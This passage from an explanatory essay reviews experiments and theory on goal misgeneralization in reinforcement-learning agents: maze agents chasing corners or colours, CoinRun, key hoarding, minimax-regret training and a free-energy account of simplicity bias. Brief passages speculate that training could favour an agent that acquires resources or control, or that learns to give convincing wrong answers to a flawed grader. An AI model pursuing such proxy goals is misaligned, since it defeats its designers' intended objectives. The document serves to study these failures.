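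So a bias can favor one goal without eliminating the other. In the earlier example with two weights, the corner supplied nine tenths of the logit and the cheese supplied the rest, and the real network also kept both goals. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) similarly reports that agents in another simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that the choice between them was often inexplicable. The paper suggests that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues at a given moment, much as distance does for the mouse.

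Langosco and colleagues found a different kind of mixture of goals in a maze game with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen.

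Langosco and colleagues describe this agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. One possible reason is that when keys are plentiful, the agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests. In training, chests were plentiful instead, but the agent still had to find a key before each reward. The goal's simplicity may have helped too, because an agent that stops when it has enough keys has to compare two quantities.

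### Simple rules first

The tree-harvesting agent described earlier, which chopped indiscriminately before it learned to hold back, comes from an experiment by Shah and colleagues. The agent earned reward for each tree it chopped, and trees grew back faster when more were standing. It learned in one continuous run, with 256 copies of its small world in parallel. Its early chopping wiped out the trees, but they eventually grew back and the agent could go on learning. The same pattern appeared with other random seeds, which set the chance elements of a training run.

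The simpler behaviour, indiscriminate chopping, earned less in the long run and the agent gave it up, so this wasn't a tie. The experiment does show the order of learning. Elliott and colleagues saw a similar order in their maze agents, whose policies went in stages from simple ones with high regret to more complex ones with low regret.

*More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a companion post to Shah and colleagues' paper, points out that the agent could not have recovered if the game had been changed slightly so that extinct trees never came back. An early preference for a simple rule can therefore have permanent effects if the agent's behaviour destroys the situations from which it would have learned something better.

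Training fits the two goals more equally in Shah and colleagues' other gridworld. The agent earns reward by collecting apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that each destroy one monster on contact. Training episodes were short and had monsters present most of the time, so shields were nearly always useful. In longer episodes, the agent eventually destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields. "Collect apples and shields" is a simpler rule than "collect apples, and shields while there are monsters", and the agent had little reason to learn the second rule in short episodes.

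### Colour, shape and a single channel

One could explain the examples so far by saying that the agents learned the simpler goal. That explanation is much harder to apply to a third experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where the mouse was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, leaving out mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. The mouse seemed to have learned to seek yellow things rather than lines.

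In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why. They first noticed that the game shrinks the original pictures before the network receives them, which made the line disappear in about half of the mazes and the gem in about a fifth. The 89 percent therefore exaggerates the mouse's preference. If we ignore the missing gems and suppose that the mouse always took the gem when it couldn't see the line, it only had to choose the gem in 78 percent of the other mazes to reach 89 percent overall.

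They then built a simpler version with five-by-five mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they were able to train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. Competence was easy to check because a trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, while a random one needed 96.

The first 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, which affected the starting weights and the mazes. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as the original mouse had. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. A preference for colour over shape can't explain this change, since neither line was yellow.

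Their proposed explanation is that the network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow consists of red and green light, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. The table shows what an agent relying on only one channel could see against a black background.

| Channel the agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
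|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Sees both | Sees only the gem | Sees only the red line |
| Green | Sees only the gem | Sees both | Sees only the green line |

An agent that relies on the green channel will pick the gem over the red line because it can't see the line. The agent seems to care about yellow, but it might prefer lines to gems whenever it can see both.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. Roughly as many preferred a red line to a green one as preferred the green, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between red and green lines predicted fairly well whether it would choose the yellow gem over the red line. The relationship was weaker than they expected, however, with the first preference accounting for 56 percent of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$).

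The even split is the most important result for the question about inductive bias. Detecting a yellow line through the red channel is exactly as simple as detecting it through the green one, by any of the usual measures, so a preference for simplicity can't explain why an agent learned one rather than the other. All 100 agents had the same architecture and training method, but different random seeds gave them opposite preferences in situations that training hadn't covered.

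Color channels didn't explain every preference. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained another 100 agents to reach a red line, which is visible in only one channel on a black background. When offered a yellow line or a red gem, roughly half of these agents pursued each. The researchers had expected no misgeneralization and couldn't explain the result.

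Only one of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained only a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their simplified mazes may have been too uniform for the agents to learn any meaningful generalisation, so the proportions may not carry over to richer environments.

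### 298 agents and 276 choices

Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training. They used eight-by-eight mazes in which each square had a one-in-five chance of being a wall. The goal was an object with a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and a fixed shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). An agent that always finds a red cross could be pursuing red objects, crosses or only red crosses, and training rewards all three equally.

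They trained one agent on each of the 12 possible objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object, which could be the one the original agent had trained on, giving 108 agents in all. They trained another 190 with a "distractor" in the maze, an object that gave no reward, for a total of 298.

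The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, more than 8 million episodes in total. The 90 percent figure for the consistency of these agents' preferences comes from the tests. It is 89.73 percent before rounding and excludes near-ties.

The scores that Brown and Young fitted to each agent's choices also showed which features the agent had learned to pursue. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence, and black had the weakest, probably because the walls were also black. Agents trained on black objects mostly went by shape. But colour sometimes mattered more. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

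These networks and the ones in the yellow-line experiments were all convolutional and learned to navigate mazes from pixels with the same algorithm, yet one set mostly appeared to go by colour and the other mostly by shape. Which feature a network follows seems to depend on details like how many pixels a cross takes up, what colour the walls are, and whether a thin line is still visible after the image is shrunk. It would therefore be a mistake to say that convolutional networks in general are biased toward colour or shape.

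### How first goals persist

Brown and Young found that agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It learned to pursue crosses but kept strong preferences for blue things and diamonds, though neither had earned it any reward for 3 million steps.

The order of training mattered a good deal when the two goals shared a feature, but not much when they didn't. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross mostly became more attracted to red. It preferred crosses much less strongly than an agent trained on the red cross from the start did. Its attraction to red already led it to approach a red cross, so the reward taught it little about the shape. This resembles gradient starvation.

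Learning a goal first can help it persist, whether it is the proxy or the intended goal, just as the starting weights could favor either one in the two-weight example. Later training on the intended goal may not remove a proxy the agent learned earlier, especially if the two goals share features.

### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young's model of these effects replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers. It describes each object by a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, so that a red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and zeros elsewhere. The value of an object to the agent is

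$$v = \phi\cdot S w$$

The ten latent variables in $w$ change during training. The saliency matrix $S$ is a ten-by-ten table that stays fixed and is the same for every agent. It sets how quickly agents learn to value each feature and how far learning about one feature affects the value of another. If the object is alone in the maze, the model gives the probability that the agent reaches it as

$$P = \frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}}$$

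With two objects, the probabilities of reaching the first, reaching the second and reaching neither are in the ratio $e^{v_1} : e^{v_2} : 1$.

To simulate a training stage, the model raises $P$ for the goal object by following the gradient, with an entropy bonus of size $\tau$. As in the passage example, the bonus stops the process when the value reaches $1/\tau$. The direction of every update is $S^{T}\phi$, whatever the current values are, so a completed stage changes the latent variables from $w_0$ to

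$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi$$

Geometrically, the settings of $w$ that give the goal a value of exactly $1/\tau$ form a flat surface, or hyperplane, in ten-dimensional space. Training moves $w$ to the nearest point on that surface. A second stage starts there and moves $w$ to the nearest point on the second goal's surface. Brown and Young call this iterated projection. It explains persistence, because moving to the nearest point changes only what the new goal requires.

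Brown and Young fitted the saliency matrix, $\tau$ and a common starting value to the agents' choices, 57 numbers in all. The strength of each feature appears on the diagonal of the matrix $SS^{T}$:

| Feature | Strength in $SS^{T}$ |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.88 |
| Ring | 6.14 |
| Plus | 6.12 |
| Blue | 4.84 |
| Red | 4.52 |
| Diamond | 3.50 |
| Black | 1.59 |

These strengths play the same role as the squares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the two-weight example. If we ignore small interactions between features, an agent trained on a red cross divides the object's value between "cross" and "red" in the ratio 8.88 to 4.52, or about two to one. For a red diamond the ratio is 3.50 to 4.52, so red gets the larger share, which is the exception Brown and Young saw in the real agents.

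The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so each stage ends when its goal is worth about 1.43. With the fitted interactions included, and with latent variables that start at zero, the formula gives these values:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
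| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The first and third agents both value a red cross at 1.43, so they do equally well on the task they trained on last. But the first values crosses at 0.97 and the third at 0.36, because the third already valued red when that stage began. The third also still values diamonds at 0.60, nearly as much as before the second stage. Reversing the order of the two stages more than doubles the final value of crosses.

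The same calculation for the blue diamond followed by the red cross shows little pressure to forget. A blue diamond is worth 1.43 after the first stage and 1.30 after the second, and the whole drop comes from slight interactions between the features. The agent never meets a blue diamond in the second stage, so nothing there penalizes it for valuing one.

### How far to trust the model

The model uses only a description of an agent's training. It predicted which of two objects the agent would prefer with 79.03 percent accuracy when only the choice between them counted, and 87.71 percent when "neither" was also a possible outcome. The 89.73 percent figure above, by contrast, came from an agent's own choices and shows that its preferences are consistent.

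Brown and Young compared several versions of the model by their modelling loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones. Giving all outcomes equal probability results in a loss of 0.368. The full model's loss is 0.151, and no model that adds separate values for colour and shape could have a loss below 0.125. A version based only on the last stage of training has a loss of 0.204, so the earlier stage matters.

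A harder test fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict agents with two. The loss was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version that ignores the first stage. This is good evidence for persistence, because the fit included no two-stage agents.

The evidence for iterated projection in particular is weaker. A version of the model that treats both stages as simultaneous had a loss of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. Brown and Young accept that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation in preferences and that their model may not fully capture the effects of order. Most of the model's explanatory power comes from which features training included and how strong they were.

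These results all come from one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. The model also relies on the assumption that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which is reasonable for red crosses but perhaps not for goals such as honesty. Brown and Young mention research suggesting that much longer training might reduce the influence of salient features and early goals.

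The limitation that worries me least in most experiments is serious here: each agent trained with a single random seed.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents developed opposite preferences when only the random seed differed, so some of the differences that Brown and Young attribute to training history could be due to chance. Brown and Young reply that their many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. That is a fair defence of their averages, such as the strength of crosses or the persistence of first goals, but not of their case studies of single agents.

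### Why these results give no base rate

Proxy goals arose readily in these experiments, in several games and with accurate rewards. This doesn't show that they arise in most training, because researchers built many of the environments to produce them. In the original maze game the cheese appears at random, and Langosco and colleagues moved it to the corner to create the ambiguity. They also found that randomising the coin's position in a small share of the CoinRun training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is.

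According to the companion post, the team knew from the start that they wanted an agent that would keep collecting shields for too long, but getting one took a lot of work. Their first agents ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster. Other agents moved more or less at random, and the team had to adjust the game until it rewarded competent planning. The tree game began as a version of the monster game in which the agent typically failed even to learn to collect shields. One example with a language model worked immediately, but many other ideas never produced a publishable example.

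In one of those failures, the team expected a language model trained on news summaries to invent facts when it summarised essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but the general impression was that "it does weird stuff", not that it competently pursued the wrong goal. This gives some support to Belrose and Pope's suggestion that a flawed objective may often lead to incompetence. Published examples of goal misgeneralization will under-represent such cases, because an agent that merely behaves oddly doesn't qualify.

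On the other hand, the post reports that the examples the team found "in the wild" appeared without any effort to produce them. There were only two, and one is doubtful. In that one, InstructGPT would explain how to rob a grocery store, although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. But the people who rated its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so some of them might have given that answer a high score, in which case the fault lay in the reward.

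Brown and Young's study comes closest to an unselected sample, because they trained agents on every combination in a fixed grid of colours and shapes instead of searching for combinations that went wrong. But in their mazes, the goal's colour and shape always appeared together unless a distractor separated them. Their results therefore provide an estimate of which feature an agent will pursue when training fits both, but not of how often that happens in ordinary training.

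## How much contrary training it takes to remove a proxy goal

Ordinary training is rarely as one-sided as a set of mazes with all the cheese in one corner. It usually includes some distinguishing situations, and by the rough inequality given earlier, a proxy survives them as long as the bias in its favour, $B$, outweighs the reward it costs:

$$B > n\,\alpha\,\Delta$$

We now write $\alpha$ instead of $\varepsilon$ for the share of distinguishing situations, because the theorems below use $\varepsilon$ for something else. As before, $\Delta$ is how much worse the proxy does in each of these situations. We could measure $B$ by adding distinguishing situations a few at a time until the proxy disappears.

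### Moving a few of the coins

Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, the game in which their agent had learned to run past the coin. They trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels that had the coin in a random place, and tested them all with randomly placed coins. Randomizing the coin in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. With their usual 100,000 levels, 2 percent would be about 2,000. They published the failure rates as a graph. In a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco about the same experiments, adamShimi reads the graph as showing that 2 percent cut the failures to a third. Fewer than 2 percent of the levels actually distinguished seeking the coin from ignoring it, because an agent that ignores the coin will hit some randomly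 placed coins by accident.

The agents may also have become less capable. Langosco and colleagues recorded a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and adamShimi notes that these failures became more frequent as the coin was placed randomly in more of the training levels. Perhaps an agent that sees a few randomly placed coins learns that running right isn't enough, but doesn't become competent at anything better. If so, some of the fall in goal misgeneralization could reflect lost competence, since an agent that dies early can't run past the coin.

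The agents' improvement carried over to coins in new places, so they had learned more than a list of exceptions to running right. It wasn't obvious that 2,000 levels would be enough for this, since an agent could have kept running right in general and learned exceptions for the levels where that failed. But in the invented units of the compression argument, 2,000 exceptions at 20 bits each would take 40,000 bits, while "get the coin" is a single rule. As that argument suggests, enough counterexamples can make a preference for simplicity favour the intended goal over the proxy.

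The kind of counterexample matters too. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 percent of the level, the agent then collected coins anywhere. A similar approach worked less well in Langosco and colleagues' maze, where the mouse kept favouring the corner until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

If simplicity alone mattered, we would expect the opposite result. As adamShimi points out, "always go right" seems much simpler than "go to the top-right corner", so the proxy in CoinRun should have had the bigger advantage over the intended goal and been harder to remove. A more likely explanation is the reward lost by following the proxy, $\Delta$. An agent that runs past a coin usually loses the whole reward, whereas a corner-seeking mouse only has to double back a few squares. Almost every maze with a large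 region is technically a distinguishing situation, but most barely penalise the proxy.

### When a proxy-seeker counts as near-optimal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) specify precisely how rare distinguishing situations can be before training stops ruling out a proxy. A level is a particular maze or game layout. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. In a $C$-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the highest possible intended reward by more than $C$.

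The words "at least one" are needed because a proxy goal may not determine every choice. Suppose a mouse in an open room can reach the corner by several equally short routes, and the cheese lies on one of them. If a corner-seeking mouse happens to take that route every time, training in that room does not push it to change.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share after deployment, with all returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training seldom finds the best possible policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it may end with any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

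Their first theorem covers the standard objective, which maximises average return over a fixed set of levels. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy that training may end with pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls short on the intended goal by more than $\beta C$.

The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy in every level, choosing the most harmful way of doing so wherever there is a choice. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most

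$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha\cdot 1 = \alpha \le \varepsilon$$

and it counts as near-optimal. For example, if 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing and the slack is 0.02, the policy passes. If 90 percent of the levels after deployment are 0.5-distinguishing, it then loses more than 0.45 on average.

The condition is stricter than necessary when mistakes lose little reward. If pursuing the proxy reduces reward by an average of $\Delta$ in distinguishing levels, the policy is near-optimal whenever $\alpha\Delta \le \varepsilon$. With $\Delta = 0.5$ and a slack of $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a policy that pursues the proxy could be near-optimal even if 4 percent of levels were distinguishing ($\alpha = 0.04$).

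This result shows that a proxy-seeking policy is among the acceptable outcomes, but not how likely training is to produce one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say explicitly that they are characterising a possibility, not modelling inductive bias. The acceptable outcomes also include policies that seek the cheese everywhere and policies that do something pointless in 1 percent of mazes. A strong enough bias toward the intended goal could make proxy goals rare even at $\alpha = 0$.

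A designer also can't look up $\varepsilon$ in advance, because how close training gets to the best policy depends partly on the network's biases. If the corner is very easy for a network to learn and the cheese is very hard, the network may keep going to the corner for a long time, which would make its slack large.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

The second theorem concerns a different objective. Imagine an adversary that sees the agent's policy and picks the distribution of levels on which it has the most regret. Training then looks for the policy that does best against this adversary:

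$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret of policy $\pi$ on the level distribution $\Lambda$. (In the policy-gradient formula, $G$ stood for the return.) This objective is called minimax expected regret. By the theorem, any policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return after deployment, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are.

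This is because the agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can be the best in every level and have zero regret whichever levels the adversary chooses. The minimum worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution of levels, including the one after deployment. Suppose a mouse ignores the cheese in only one maze in a million but has a regret of 0.5 there. Its average regret in ordinary training is negligible, but its regret against the adversary is 0.5, because the adversary will choose that maze every time.

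This guarantee requires much more of training than the standard objective does. A slack of 0.02 now means losing no more than 0.02 in every maze, not just on average. The adversary must also be able to produce the relevant levels. If it finds only nearly the worst ones, the guarantee weakens in proportion. Like the first theorem, this one doesn't involve inductive bias. A bias toward the corner can't produce a corner-seeking policy that satisfies the objective, but it might prevent training from satisfying the objective.

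An adversary that minimised the agent's reward wouldn't work as well, because it could choose mazes with the cheese walled off, where every policy scores zero and the agent has nothing to learn. Maximising regret avoids this, because an unsolvable maze gives no regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against a reward-minimising adversary can still allow goal misgeneralization when the best achievable reward is low in some levels.

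### From one level in ten to one in 100,000

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three small grid worlds to compare regret-based training with the ordinary method, domain randomisation, which draws new levels from a fixed distribution throughout training. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison. They tested every agent only on distinguishing levels.

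| World | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect more keys than the chests require | About 10% |

Agents trained with smaller shares of distinguishing levels still did well in non-distinguishing levels and competently pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones, so this was goal misgeneralization and not a loss of skill. The change was gradual, however. When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, agents trained with more distinguishing levels found it in a larger proportion of places.

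The tenfold difference between the corner and the dish is a clue about inductive bias. Both proxies are wrong in the same way, but the corner never moves, whereas the mouse has to locate the dish before heading for it, as it does with cheese. The corner may therefore have a larger advantage in simplicity, which would explain why it takes more counterexamples to remove. The CoinRun result fits this explanation less well, because a proxy that seems even simpler became much rarer at 2 percent. The games differ in too many other ways for these percentages to measure the strength of the bias directly.

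For regret-based training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two existing methods, one of which stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them. For example, suppose that one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, and that a corner-seeking mouse loses 0.5 in each of those and 0.02 in every other level. If the adversary samples 10,000 levels and keeps the 100 with the highest regret, it keeps all ten distinguishing levels. Their share rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, about the share that ordinary training needed in the corner mazes.

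The other method, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the stored levels, so one maze that reveals the mouse's mistake can lead to a family of similar mazes.

In the corner mazes, both methods worked when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some versions worked with fewer. The strongest version combined ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze with a separate algorithm. It was robust in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

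Designers of real systems usually can't calculate regret exactly. They can more practically estimate it by comparing the agent's current score in a level with its best score there so far. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests. In the distinguishing levels, chests are scarce and an agent is unlikely to get a high score by luck, so its best score stays low and its estimated regret is small. The adversary is then less likely to choose the levels in which the proxy does the most harm.

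At $\alpha = 0$, where the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels, whether ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization depended on which edits were allowed. In the main experiments, edits couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization. The designers wouldn't have needed to suspect that the mouse was after the corner, as long as their editor could move the cheese.

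### A price for complexity

These experiments measure how much contrary training is enough in particular games, but they don't explain why. A theory by Elliott and colleagues (January 2026, revised November) specifies the form of $B$ for the idealised learner described earlier, which assigns probabilities to policies.

For a group of similar weight settings around one policy, the theory calculates a quantity called the free energy:

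$$F \approx nG + \lambda \log n$$

A policy's probability is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is its free energy, so policies with lower free energy are more probable. $G$ is the policy's average regret per episode, $n$ is the number of episodes, and the logarithm is natural. $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely training has to set the weights to get this policy.

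More exactly, some nearby weight settings have regret less than a small amount $t$ above the policy's. As $t$ shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to $t^{\lambda}$. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ whose best value is zero. If the extra regret is $w^2$, then keeping it below 0.0001 means keeping $w$ within 0.01 of zero, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the extra regret is $w^4$, $w$ can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, and $\lambda$ is 1/4. If the weight doesn't affect regret, $\lambda$ is 0. A network can therefore have millions of weights and still implement a policy that is simple in this sense.

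This also explains the logarithm. After $n$ episodes, the learner can rule out weight settings with extra regret much above $1/n$. The remaining settings around a policy have a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, and minus the logarithm of that volume is $\lambda \log n$.

Now compare a simple policy that has some regret with a more complex one that has less. Let $\delta G$ be the difference in regret and $\delta\lambda$ the difference in complexity. The learner favours the simple policy as long as

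$$\delta\lambda \log n > n\,\delta G$$

This has the same form as the inequality at the start of this section. If the simple policy is a proxy, $\delta G$ is $\alpha\Delta$ and the bias $B$ is $\delta\lambda \log n$. The bias grows with more training, but much more slowly than the cost of the proxy does. The learner switches to the complex policy at the number of episodes $n^*$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

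### From "up and left" to the cheese

Elliott and colleagues looked for such switches in a real network trained with plain REINFORCE. The mouse moved around an open room of 11 by 11 squares. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and in a random square in the other 60 percent. The mouse and the cheese can be placed in only 14,520 ways, so the researchers could calculate the policy's regret exactly at any point in training.

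The mouse typically went through three stages, with long periods of little change between fairly sudden transitions:

| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The averages come from 25 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Regret fell at each transition and the estimated coefficient rose, as the theory predicts.

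Far more of the training was contrary here than in CoinRun, yet the mouse still headed for the corner for a long time. Stopping one of the runs at its 2,000th checkpoint would have produced a corner-seeking mouse. Elliott and colleagues contrast this with the common assumption that training gradually refines an early policy. In their account, a later policy can work quite differently from the one it replaces, and an agent may fall short of the best policy because training still favors a simpler one at that amount of data.

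They also varied how much a delay reduced the mouse's reward. Each extra step multiplied the reward for the cheese by a discount factor, so a ten-step detour reduced the reward by 26 percent when the factor was 0.97 but only 10 percent when it was 0.99. When detours reduced the reward less, the mouse took longer to reach the second stage. This fits the formula, since a smaller difference in regret should delay the switch. In some settings the mouse went straight from the first stage to the third. This is also consistent with the formula, because the intermediate policy appears only if it overtakes the first policy before the third does.

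In every run, the coefficient also fell slowly during the third stage, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The network seems to have kept finding simpler ways to produce the same policy after its regret had stopped improving. This is some evidence that pressure toward simplicity can continue during longer training without any pressure from reward, as the argument about detours to reward requires.

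### Working out a switch point

The measured coefficients can illustrate how long a simple proxy might last. The third stage's mean is about 202.5 higher than the second's. Suppose a corner policy and a cheese policy differ by that much in complexity, and the corner policy loses an average of 0.5 in each situation that distinguishes them. The table gives the resulting switch points, which are not forecasts for any real system.

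| Share of distinguishing situations | Regret gap, $\delta G$ | Episodes before the switch | Distinguishing episodes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| 2% | 0.01 | 250,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.001 | 3 million | 6,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.0001 | 35 million | 7,000 |

As a check on the second row, 202.5 divided by 0.01 is 20,250, which is close to 250,000 divided by its natural logarithm (about 12.4).

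As distinguishing situations become rarer, the proxy lasts far longer, but the number of distinguishing episodes the learner needs rises only slowly. If real training behaved like this, designers could make up for a small share of contrary examples by training for longer. In the one direct test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained for substantially longer on the cheese and the dish, and ordinary training became only slightly more robust. That doesn't refute the formula, because doubling the training would only roughly halve the share needed, a small improvement when the shares tested range from one in ten to one in 100,000.

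With no regret gap, the odds in favour of the simpler policy are about $n^{\delta\lambda}$ to one, so they keep growing with more training. The figure of 202.5 wouldn't apply here, though. If the cheese is always in the corner, regret doesn't depend on what the mouse would do about cheese elsewhere, so both coefficients would have to be measured again.

Elliott and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off could favour an agent that acquires resources or control. In a large set of varied environments, the best policy would recognise each environment and act accordingly. Acquiring resources may be a simpler policy that works fairly well in most of them, so training might favour it despite some regret. The reward lost by hoarding may therefore not be enough to remove the behaviour if the alternative is much more complex.

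The episode counts are only rough estimates, partly because the coefficients varied a good deal between networks, with standard deviations of 47 in the second stage and 85 in the third. The switch in the second row would come after about 120,000 episodes if $\delta\lambda$ were 100, and after about 390,000 if it were 300.

A bigger problem is that the formula's prediction depends on the scale of the rewards, which may have little effect on the agent. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves $\lambda$ unchanged but makes $\delta G$ ten times larger, which moves the predicted switch from 250,000 episodes to 20,000. Many real training methods would hardly respond to such a change. Langosco and colleagues' setup, for instance, rescales rewards automatically.

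The formula is also less well established for proxies than for the best policies. Elliott and colleagues prove it for policies with the lowest possible regret, provided that an agent can't get more reward by luck than the best policy gets on average. For a policy that is only the best among its neighbours, as a proxy that loses reward would be, they need a further condition that must be checked in each case.

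Finally, nobody has proved how the idealised learner relates to SGD. The learner compares all settings of the weights, while SGD can move only in small steps from its current one. In plain REINFORCE, an episode with no reward doesn't change the weights. If a mouse heads for the corner and gets no cheese, it learns nothing from that episode, however clear a counterexample it was. It learns to follow the cheese only from episodes in which it reaches some, perhaps by accident. The experiment supports the predicted order of the stages, but gives much less support to any particular number of episodes.

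### Rewards in the situations that matter

In all of these experiments, the reward was correct in the distinguishing situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say their approach assumes this, and note that rewards may well be wrong in unusual cases. A designer who overlooked a situation when choosing the training levels may also have overlooked it when writing the reward function.

If so, a regret-based adversary could make matters worse. Suppose a grader gives full marks to a convincing wrong answer on one task in 1,000. An agent with the intended goal answers correctly and scores less than it could have, so it has high regret on that task. The adversary would then select the task repeatedly, and training would teach the agent to give the convincing wrong answer. The mechanism that removes a proxy goal when rewards are accurate would, in this case, push the agent toward reward-seeking.

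Sometimes designers can't train in any situation that distinguishes the proxy goal from the intended one, such as when questions are too difficult for humans to evaluate. For these cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to research in which an agent detects that it is in unfamiliar surroundings and accepts a penalty to ask an expert what to do. They suggest treating the intended goal as uncertain and looking for ways to reward safe behaviour when designers can reach such situations but can't score them reliably.

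## What language models learn from reinforcement and narrow training

Unlike the maze agents, a language model already has concepts of instructions, graders, helpful assistants and villains when reinforcement learning begins. Relying more on one of these concepts may be an easier way to raise its reward than learning a new response to some feature of its input. That could favour the intended goal, but many rival goals also draw on concepts the model already has. One is following the written specification, which Kokotajlo considers closer to the training process than the developers' unwritten intentions, because a grading model reads it when scoring answers.

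The evidence comes from two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers supply the answers and the algorithm makes the model more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the algorithm makes the ones that score well more likely. The argument for proxy goals is about reinforcement, but many of the most detailed experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and their results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

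### When the right answer is always A

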